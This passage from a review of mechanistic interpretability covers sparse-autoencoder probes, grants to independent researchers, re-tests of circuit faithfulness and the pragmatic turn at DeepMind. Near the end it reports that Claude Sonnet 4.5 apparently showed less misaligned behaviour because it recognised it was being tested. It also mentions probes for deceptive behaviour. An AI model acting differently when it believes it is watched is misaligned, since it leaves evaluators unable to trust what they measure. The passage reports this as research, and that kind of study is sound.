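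An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 in training and more than 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted it well but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, so the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

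The DeepMind team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had overinvested in them. Its study and the MATS stream's are not fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. But the DeepMind team also cited Apollo Research's finding that linear probes were better than autoencoders at detecting deceptive behavior, and other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models.

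### Doubts about the features themselves

Other results cast doubt on the early evidence for the method. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar quality scores for trained transformers and ones with random weights. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so high scores alone don't show that a dictionary has found what a model learned. Cunningham's team had compared its features with random directions in a trained model, which is a different test.

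In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, where Conjecture's autoencoder had done well. Theirs recovered only 9% of the true features, so Conjecture's success doesn't carry over to all artificial data, let alone to language models.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Huben objected to naming a feature after the examples that activate it most. By his rough reading of a graph, Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was clearly about the bridge in less than 10% of its activations. He also thought autoencoders at the time failed to find specific features a researcher had chosen in advance, which matters when checking a model for something dangerous.

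### The case for keeping them

The best argument for autoencoders is that they can find things nobody thought to look for. They train on activations alone, without the labeled examples of a concept that a probe needs. Smith and his colleagues benefited from this in their own experiment, where one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. This led them to realize that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. They conceded that simpler methods might have found the problem too.

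They also doubted whether their test was fair. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not represent it with just one or a few features. They couldn't tell which flaws were fundamental and which were fixable, and noted that a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, had made substantial progress on some of them. They still expected the tools to help researchers investigate puzzling behavior.

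*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists earlier successes, including removing bias from classifiers and finding unwanted features in a model trained to predict human preferences. In another, when labeled data was scarce, ablating autoencoder features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for search patterns). But each study looked at a single example, and some were stricter about baselines than others. Researchers have kept trying new applications. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work on filtering training data, removing knowledge from models and strengthening refusals.

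## Grants to independent researchers and their later jobs

Logan Smith, listed as Logan Riggs on the 2023 sparse-autoencoder paper, received $40,000 every six months for two years from the Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations and makes small grants intended to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund also paid stipends to two of Smith's coauthors, Hoagy Cunningham and Aidan Ewart, so none of the three needed an employer to do the research.

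### Applying for a stipend

Applicants described a project and proposed a budget. One of the fund's managers assessed the application and adjusted the budget, and two senior people then reviewed the amount. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant got an answer in 29 days (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Most stipends for interpretability lasted three months to a year, and anyone who wanted to continue had to apply again. Some grants also covered computing costs. Yuxiao Li, for example, received a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for compute.

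The fund often aimed to pay grantees about 70% of what it thought they would earn in industry, so someone who could earn $100,000 a year would get $35,000 for six months. It wanted to pay enough to keep good people from taking industry jobs, but not so much that it attracted people looking for easy money. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees because they pay for their own health insurance and other costs.

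Many applicants had published little, so managers relied on references and early results. Four people from MATS wanted to extend their study of how language models represent truth. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, considered how likely the team was to succeed and whether success would help alignment. He expected only a modest benefit, and none of the four had an established research record, but strong references made him more confident. The team received $167,480 for six months.

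Managers also backed work they doubted. Habryka disagreed with much of Alex Turner's research agenda but considered the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed his own views might be wrong. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explain in *May 2023 to March 2024* that when managers disagreed, the fund leaned toward paying if one was very excited and the others were neutral. They thought this was more likely to find a big success than choosing projects that everyone mildly liked.

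Someone answering for the Long-Term Future Fund in the comments on its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* guessed that managers made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for 5% to 20% of grants.

Lightspeed Grants, another program open to individuals, used about five evaluators. Lightcone Infrastructure wrote in *Launching Lightspeed Grants* that it chose them for their reasoning ability and their networks, which included applicants and references. Knowing an applicant or their references helps an evaluator judge someone who has no publications, but it also favors people who already know someone in the field.

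### Interpretability grants from 2022 to 2024

The table gives examples of grants to named people. Most come from Bergal and colleagues' report and the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*. ARM Fund, a newer fund with the same grantmaking team, lists Arthur Conmy's grant without a date in *Grants*. Bryce Meyer's second grant comes from Longterm Wiki (2026), a website that copies funders' databases. The two main lists don't record outcomes, so the last column gives related work found in other sources.

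| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Related work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2022 | Nicholas Greig | $12,990 | Neural network interpretability | – |
| Oct 2022 | Hoagy Cunningham | $20,000 | Six months on preventing hidden messages in interpretable representations | – |
| Feb 2023 | Joseph Bloom | $50,000 | Six months on circuits in a model that plays simple games | Later moved to sparse autoencoders |
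| Mar 2023 | Turner and his team | $115,411 | Controlling a network through its internal activity | Post on steering GPT-2 XL |
| Jul 2023 | Sviatoslav Chalnev | $35,000 | Six months on research and open-source tools | – |
| Aug 2023 | Bilal Chughtai | $48,084 | Six months on superposition in attention heads, supervised by Nanda | – |
| Aug 2023 | Bryce Meyer | $50,000 | Open-source tools | TransformerLens |
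| Aug 2023 | Nathaniel Monson | $70,000 | Six months of study, with the goal of solving one of Nanda's 200 problems | – |
| Oct 2023 | Bilal Chughtai | $42,460 | Research with David Bau | – |
| Oct 2023 | Logan Smith | $40,000 | Sparse autoencoders | Sparse-autoencoder paper |
| Oct 2023 | Hoagy Cunningham | $35,923 | A paper on sparse coding and further research | Sparse-autoencoder paper |
| Oct 2023 | Aidan Ewart | $7,929 | Six months of part-time interpretability research | Sparse-autoencoder paper |
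| Dec 2023 | Thomas Kwa | $75,000 | Six months on interpretability and control | – |
| Jan 2024 | Chris Mathwin | $28,325 | Six months on the attention mechanism | – |
| Apr 2024 | Bryce Meyer | $90,000 | A year of maintaining TransformerLens | TransformerLens |
| Undated | Arthur Conmy | $52,000 | Six months of research with Nanda | – |

The fund's two lists contain about 30 grants to named individuals for interpretability, depending on which borderline cases are counted. They range from $2,500 to $220,000, with a median of about $40,000. The largest was a year's stipend for Turner, and some of the smallest covered only computing or travel. Six-month stipends not described as part-time ranged from $20,000 to $75,000.

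Several recipients had entered the field through the same hackathons and programs as other newcomers. Mathwin had worked on the pronoun circuit at the January 2023 hackathon, and his teammate Guillaume Corlouer got $6,800 that June to study whether transformers learn to search. David Lindner and Jeremy Scheurer got a $4,300 grant to take part in REMIX.

Some people received more than one grant. Oscar Balcells Obeso got $40,356 in April 2024 to study why chat models refuse requests. That July, he and Javier Ferrando received $60,000 to apply interpretability to hallucinations, according to Longterm Wiki.

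The lists are incomplete. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 25 recipients asked the fund to withhold their names, and another 13, who received $529,819 in total, asked it not to publish reports on their grants. The fund doesn't name the people it rejected, so readers can't use the lists to compare rejected and successful applicants. Dates can also differ between records. The fund's report dates Meyer's $50,000 grant to August 2023, while Longterm Wiki gives April.

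Other funders' records are harder to combine with these. The Survival and Flourishing Fund included Lightspeed's grants in its own table. Manifund, a funding website, hosts both grants and recipients' progress reports. Some of its grants were very small. Longterm Wiki lists a $4,000 grant to Tom McGrath in May 2024 to train open-source sparse autoencoders.

### What organizations received

Redwood Research received much larger grants. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, gave it four grants totaling $9.42 million in 2021 and added $10.7 million over 18 months in August 2022, bringing the total to $20.12 million. Open Philanthropy reports giving a further $5.3 million after that.

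The first $20.12 million would have paid for about 500 individual grants of the median size. It is also more than the roughly $17.5 million that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out across all subjects, including biosecurity and AI governance, between January 2022 and March 2024.

This comparison can't show that individual grants were a better use of money. Redwood did other research besides interpretability, and about a third of its funding paid for Constellation, an office it ran for several groups. The individual grant amounts also exclude much of what the research cost. Mentors gave their time, often while another employer paid them, and companies supplied the computing power for the sparse-autoencoder team's paper.

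Open Philanthropy also supported organizations that trained or employed interpretability researchers. Its grant records list $2,178,700 to Apollo Research, in *Apollo Research general support*, and $1,095,017 to Northeastern University in 2024 for research on interpreting language models. The Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022 and Apart Research $272,800 in March 2024.

### After the collapse of FTX

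The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which also ended its charitable Future Fund. A regranting scheme backed by FTX had paid for Nanda's work on grokking. Redwood never received $6.6 million that the Future Fund had granted it.

Less money was also available to people who depended on other funders, and the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023.

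By July 2023, the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about what it had been spending each month that spring. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard.

FTX was only part of the cause. The Long-Term Future Fund was also trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 45% of its money in 2022. Open Philanthropy agreed to add $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million, to ease the change. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later increases in the standard for grants to the fund's shortage of cash. The standard peaked around September 2023 and had fallen back to its early-2023 level by the time they wrote. From May 2023 to March 2024, the fund accepted 19.3% of applications, down from 37.4% in the previous period.

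### What recipients did next

Joseph Bloom studied computational biology before moving to AI safety. A reference told the Long-Term Future Fund that he was among the top three participants in ARENA, and Larsen liked his first results on a decision transformer, a model trained to choose actions in a simple environment. After the grant, Bloom received more funding and became one of two maintainers of TransformerLens. He also led ARENA's career development program, according to a profile he wrote.

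In a progress report on Manifund, Bloom wrote that his research on decision transformers had gone more slowly than he expected and that other people's progress may have made some of it redundant. After consulting other researchers, he switched to sparse autoencoders and language models, then released the GPT-2 Small dictionaries and wrote SAELens. His best-known tools came from a different project than the one the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for in February 2023.

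In June 2023, the fund paid $50,000 for Jay Bailey, who created the open-problems spreadsheet, to work on Bloom's first project for six months.

Jessica Rumbelow started her own company, Leap Laboratories. Matthew Gray recommended $195,000 in seed funding for it, mainly because of her work with Matthew Watkins on strange tokens. The amount was nearly five times the median individual grant, but it had to fund a new research organization for a year.

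Two grants, awarded two months apart, let Bilal Chughtai work with Nanda and then with the professor David Bau. In 2025 he was the second author of the large review of open problems. Arthur Conmy's grant paid for six months of research with Nanda, and he now mentors for MATS.

Bryce Meyer has continued to maintain TransformerLens on a series of grants. After the $50,000 and $90,000 stipends, Manifund gave him $30,000 in July 2025, which Longterm Wiki describes as bridge funding. If his year-long stipend began in April 2024, it ran out about three months before this grant. People across the field relied on his work, but he didn't have the steady income of a maintainer employed by a company.

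Zhang believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers who worked on sparse autoencoders, but did not name them. The funds' lists don't include recipients' later jobs, so they don't show what share went to AI companies, to nonprofits or outside the field.

### Arguments for and against individual grants

Individual grants can support people whom employers overlook. Larsen told Bloom to apply to AI safety organizations because he thought people usually got more done there than on their own. But he doubted anyone would hire Bloom for such competitive jobs, so he thought funding Bloom's independent work was a great option.

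The sparse-autoencoder work is probably the best evidence that this approach can succeed. Zhang considered it and Anthropic's similar research among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. A senior technical researcher strongly disagreed about how much credit the independent team deserved, arguing that Anthropic had shown the method was worth extending, while the independent results had not settled the matter. Zhang found this objection plausible but not overwhelming. Even if it is right, the grants helped several people gain experience with a method that a major laboratory was also pursuing.

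Grants could also pay for tasks that independent researchers might otherwise skip. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to work with outside writers on turning forum posts about steering into academic papers. The fund hoped that academic criticism would make the research more rigorous. The grant led to two preprints, but neither had appeared in a conference or journal when Zhang and colleagues wrote their report. The fund's managers worried that better steering might also make AI systems more commercially useful, but Zhang thought that making the grant was probably the right decision.

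The main drawback for recipients was insecurity. Bergal and colleagues acknowledged that the grants came without health insurance, an office or administrative help, and often offered less financial security than a job. When the fund considered paying for a master's degree, its managers thought a university would provide more social support and better safeguards for mental health than independent research.

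Supervision varied. Chughtai named Nanda and Bau in grant applications, and Monson had a professor as an adviser, but the stated purposes of other grants don't mention a mentor. Caleb Parikh, who wrote the fund's assessment of MATS, noted that an internship at an organization leads more naturally to a job with a manager. Many MATS scholars instead went on to independent grants or kept working with the same mentor.

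When laboratories hired grant recipients, the grants looked more successful, but independent research became harder to sustain. Parikh wrote that some recipients could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI laboratory. A fund paying 70% of an ordinary industry salary could not match that. When a recipient leaves, the laboratory gains a trained researcher, and people outside may lose a collaborator or a maintainer. The field still benefits if the recipient keeps publishing, but the laboratory can decide what they study and share.

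### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund had become stricter about mechanistic interpretability grants by spring 2024. Zhang and colleagues gave the field's success as one reason, since other funders and employers had become more interested in it, partly because of work by the fund's own recipients. The fund also wanted to encourage other kinds of technical safety research. Zhang and colleagues described the change as mild to moderate and remained broadly optimistic about the field.

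Training programs continued to receive larger sums. Open Philanthropy gave ARENA £845,790, about $1.04 million, to follow up a July 2024 grant. By 2026, MATS's extensions also lasted longer than many individual stipends from 2023. A newcomer who gets into MATS can have a mentor, colleagues and a budget without arranging each separately, but admission is much more competitive than in 2023.

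## How community results held up when re-tested

The circuits that community researchers published in 2022 and 2023 had usually passed only tests chosen by the researchers themselves. Other people ran stricter tests in 2023 and 2024. Some of these testers had come through the same hackathons and mentorship programs. Joseph Miller had found the "an" neuron at a hackathon, Bilal Chughtai had come through MATS and then worked on grants, and Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange were at MATS.

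### What the 87% measured

Redwood reported that its name-prediction circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 Small's behavior. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much such figures depend on how researchers measure them. They listed six choices that go into a faithfulness test, including what to ablate, what value to put in its place, and at which token positions. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same choices.

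Redwood had described its circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads, which affects every later part of the model that uses their output. When Miller and his coauthors ablated connections at the positions Redwood had specified, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that on a typical prompt the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Other changes lowered the score, such as ablating at every position, or using replacement values from single three-name prompts instead of averages over many.

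The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 logits above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 logit above it on another, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 1.5. Redwood's method divides the circuit's average by the model's, which gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. The second method also produced substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

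The average also hid large differences between prompts. Scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Such scores can arise when the full model assigns the two names nearly equal probabilities, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommended also reporting the worst cases.

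They didn't propose a single correct test, because they thought the choice of ablation partly defines the task. When activations outside the circuit are replaced with Redwood's averages, the circuit only has to determine which name the model outputs. It would also need the parts that make the model output a name at all if those activations were set to zero.

Miller and his coauthors showed the same effect in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a human-written program, so the correct circuit is known. The network computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the network, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier study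 had tested three automatic methods that searched for the circuit under ablation with values from other inputs, but it compared their results with the circuit for zero ablation, and all three seemed to fall short. When the ablations matched and all three methods searched for connections instead of whole components, they recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Six circuits under statistical tests

Faithfulness scores also have no set threshold for passing. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) defined what an ideal circuit should do and built statistical tests from that definition. One coauthor, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had worked on causal scrubbing. The team tested the name-prediction, greater-than and docstring circuits, an induction circuit from a small model, and two circuits in networks built from known programs.

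In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model do the task on the same random prompts. If they are equally good, each should beat the other about half the time:

|P(circuit scores higher) − 1/2| < 0.1

For the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and run the rest of the model. If the circuit held everything relevant to the task, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score.

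The minimality test checks for connections the circuit doesn't need. To measure how much a useless connection matters, the team added random paths to the circuit, deleted one connection from them at a time, and recorded the effect. Each real connection had to matter more than 90% of the random ones did, and the circuit failed if the data clearly showed that any connection did not.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
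|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name prediction | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit reaching 99% of the model's score on every prompt would fail, because it would score below the model in every comparison. But a pass on equivalence or independence means only that the researchers found no significant violation, and they did not measure how often their tests would miss one. Only two of the discovered circuits passed any test, and both came from toy models.

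The minimality failures are more informative. Shi's team could delete about half of the connections in Hanna's greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in Redwood's, with little change in faithfulness. This doesn't contradict Redwood's minimality check, which tested heads rather than connections.

The circuits did much better when compared with random parts of the same model. The name-prediction and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random subnetworks 90% as large as the whole model. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing a random set of connections of the same size from outside the circuit. Shi and colleagues concluded that the circuits fell short of the ideal but were far from arbitrary.

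They also found a problem with judging circuits by the damage their removal causes. On the name-prediction and greater-than tasks, replacing the values on every connection in the model with values from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when they replaced the values with zeros instead.

### When patching a direction misleads

A single MLP can carry many features, so some researchers patch just one direction in its activations. If x is the activation on the current prompt, y is the activation on another prompt, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

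x′ = x + (v · y − v · x) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing a model's activations along a direction can change its answer as expected even when the model doesn't store the feature along that direction. They had posted an earlier version of the paper on LessWrong.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input z. It computes three hidden numbers, h = (z, 0, z), and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. Only the third number contributes to the output, because the first is multiplied by zero and the second, which could affect the output, is always zero.

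With an input of 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Patching from a run with an input of 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden numbers to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1, or 5. Patching h₃ instead would also make the output 5. The patch works because h₁ differs between the two inputs and h₂ can influence the output, although the network never uses either of them to copy a number.

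An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and his coauthors studied the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers in Redwood's circuit. Redwood had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov's team used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the order of the two names, both in this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. DAS trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer.

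| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the queries of the three name movers can't read it.)

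Removing the part that should not matter eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual stream direction's effect. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since the test sentences used new names, places and templates. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and a random MLP can't have learned the order of the names.

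"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" (2023) showed that patching one direction in GPT-2 XL's activations could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when the patch left out the part of that direction that is disconnected from the model's output. The paper also showed that ROME, a method for editing facts, does something approximately equivalent to this patching. This could explain why other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

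### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), most of them at Stanford, had developed DAS. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a genuine representation will usually also have a disconnected part.

They made the point with the copying network, where anyone would agree that the third hidden number is the right answer. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction and patched what was left, an input of 5 moved the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject the right answer.

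This result depends on scaling. The remaining part of the direction is shorter than 1, and rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse, but it reduces the loss. The test still can't tell the two candidate directions apart, because the misleading one also gives 5 after rescaling. This network's output depends on only one direction, so both candidates reduce to that direction. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial in the toy network, so the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

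Wu's team thought this evidence was weak. The patch in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. They also objected to measuring the fall in logit difference, since a drop in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% can cut the logit difference by about 50%. This is possible, but GPT-2 Small usually gives the right name a much higher probability to begin with. At its average logit difference of about 3.5, a fall of 46.7% lowers the odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and his coauthors had also argued that several parts of a model often share a signal, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself.

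The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov's team had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Wu's team expected such directions to fail on other facts, and said they would not have endorsed the design. Makelov also concluded that nobody should use a patch like this to locate a fact, so the two groups mostly agreed on the practical question.

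They also agreed on the measurements. Wu's team repeated the name-order experiment and got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. It then tested the heads in layer 8 separately. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10, both S-inhibition heads in Redwood's circuit, weakened the effect most. But patching 8.6 alone changed no answers, and patching both changed fewer than 20%. The team concluded that the signal is spread over all the heads in the layer. So Redwood had picked out the right heads, but they seem to contribute less by themselves than its diagram suggests.

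Makelov, Lange and Nanda commented on a draft of the reply, which called their contribution extremely valuable.

### Tests with known answers

These disputes are hard to settle in GPT-2 Small because nobody knows the true circuit. One alternative is to test whether people can find an answer that is known but hidden from them. In 2023, Stephen Casper trained networks on data he had labeled with secret rules and challenged others to recover the rules. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn succeeded.

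*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set up a standing benchmark for interpretability methods. Its coauthors included Michael Hanna, who had led the greater-than study. For one test, the team trained a model to predict names using a circuit they had specified, then checked whether a method ranked that circuit's connections above the others.

The rest of the benchmark has no answer key. It covers name prediction, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and grade-school science questions, in four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-2 Small got 92% on name prediction but no more than 10% on any other task, so researchers could use it to study little of what people now want explained. The benchmark fixes the altered prompts that supply replacement values, so researchers can't get different scores by choosing their own. It also keeps a private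 test set, with names that don't appear in the public data.

A method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that uses a share k of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

both taken from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD (circuit-model distance) is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes. Redwood's negative name movers show why both are useful. Leaving them out can push faithfulness to 130%, which improves the first score but adds 0.3 to the gap in the second. Researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for both aims.

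The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's importance, for example from gradients, or learned which connections to switch off. DAS was the best method for finding particular variables. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons, much as in the probing studies. Mueller and colleagues took the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress. However, the scores measure whether a method finds the parts that matter, so a method could score well even if no one could explain what those parts compute.

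### The pragmatic turn

Even with better tests, it remains unclear whether reverse-engineering whole models is a realistic goal. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said publicly that it had given up that goal for its own work. The team thought networks have some clear structure that drives much of their behavior, plus many messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. In its view, researchers had succeeded with the clear structure but made little headway on the rest. Greenblatt had reached much the same view at Redwood after studying "is" and "was".

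The team also blamed the way it had measured progress. It had spent much of 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without using more features, but nobody could say how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible. The team learned far more from testing the autoencoders on specific tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

Besides Nanda's usual advice to try the simplest method first, the guidance now included choosing a task that has a checkable result and stands in for a real safety problem. Researchers could still follow their curiosity, but they should stop after a set period, perhaps two weeks, and look for a task that would test whether they had learned anything.

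Nanda's team took its main example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction might also have contained something that caused bad behavior, though Nanda's team doubted this. The technique closely resembles the steering in Turner's forum post, and sparse autoencoders did not outperform it.

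That counts in favor of the community's methods, but the team was more critical of the models the community usually studied. It thought that toy models and GPT-2 Small were so far from current systems that a project might study quirks that don't generalize. It still thought good projects on them were possible, but wanted a more convincing reason for each one. All the circuits Shi tested came from models like these.

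### Objections to the turn

Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that major discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. He saw a wider loss of ambition in AI safety, though he later clarified that he was thinking more of other work than of this team's. Someone else replied that nearly all progress comes in modest steps, and that many people don't think safety depends on a deep theory of intelligence.

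A long-standing skeptic of mechanistic interpretability objected from the opposite position. He thanked Nanda for changing course openly, but considered the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the community for deferring to admired researchers. The team credited Shlegeris, Greenblatt, Casper, Steinhardt and others with making its points earlier.

The group accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, but its members disagreed about how much of it there should be. They wanted some people to keep trying to reverse-engineer models, but thought the field already had more curiosity-driven work than it needed. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the Sonnet 4.5 work, disagreed about method, finding tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help in reaching it.

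People also disagreed about who the advice suits best. One supporter thought it suited large laboratories especially well because they have the resources to work through a series of impressive tasks. Nanda's team thought it might help outsiders even more, since simple methods need less computing power and software.
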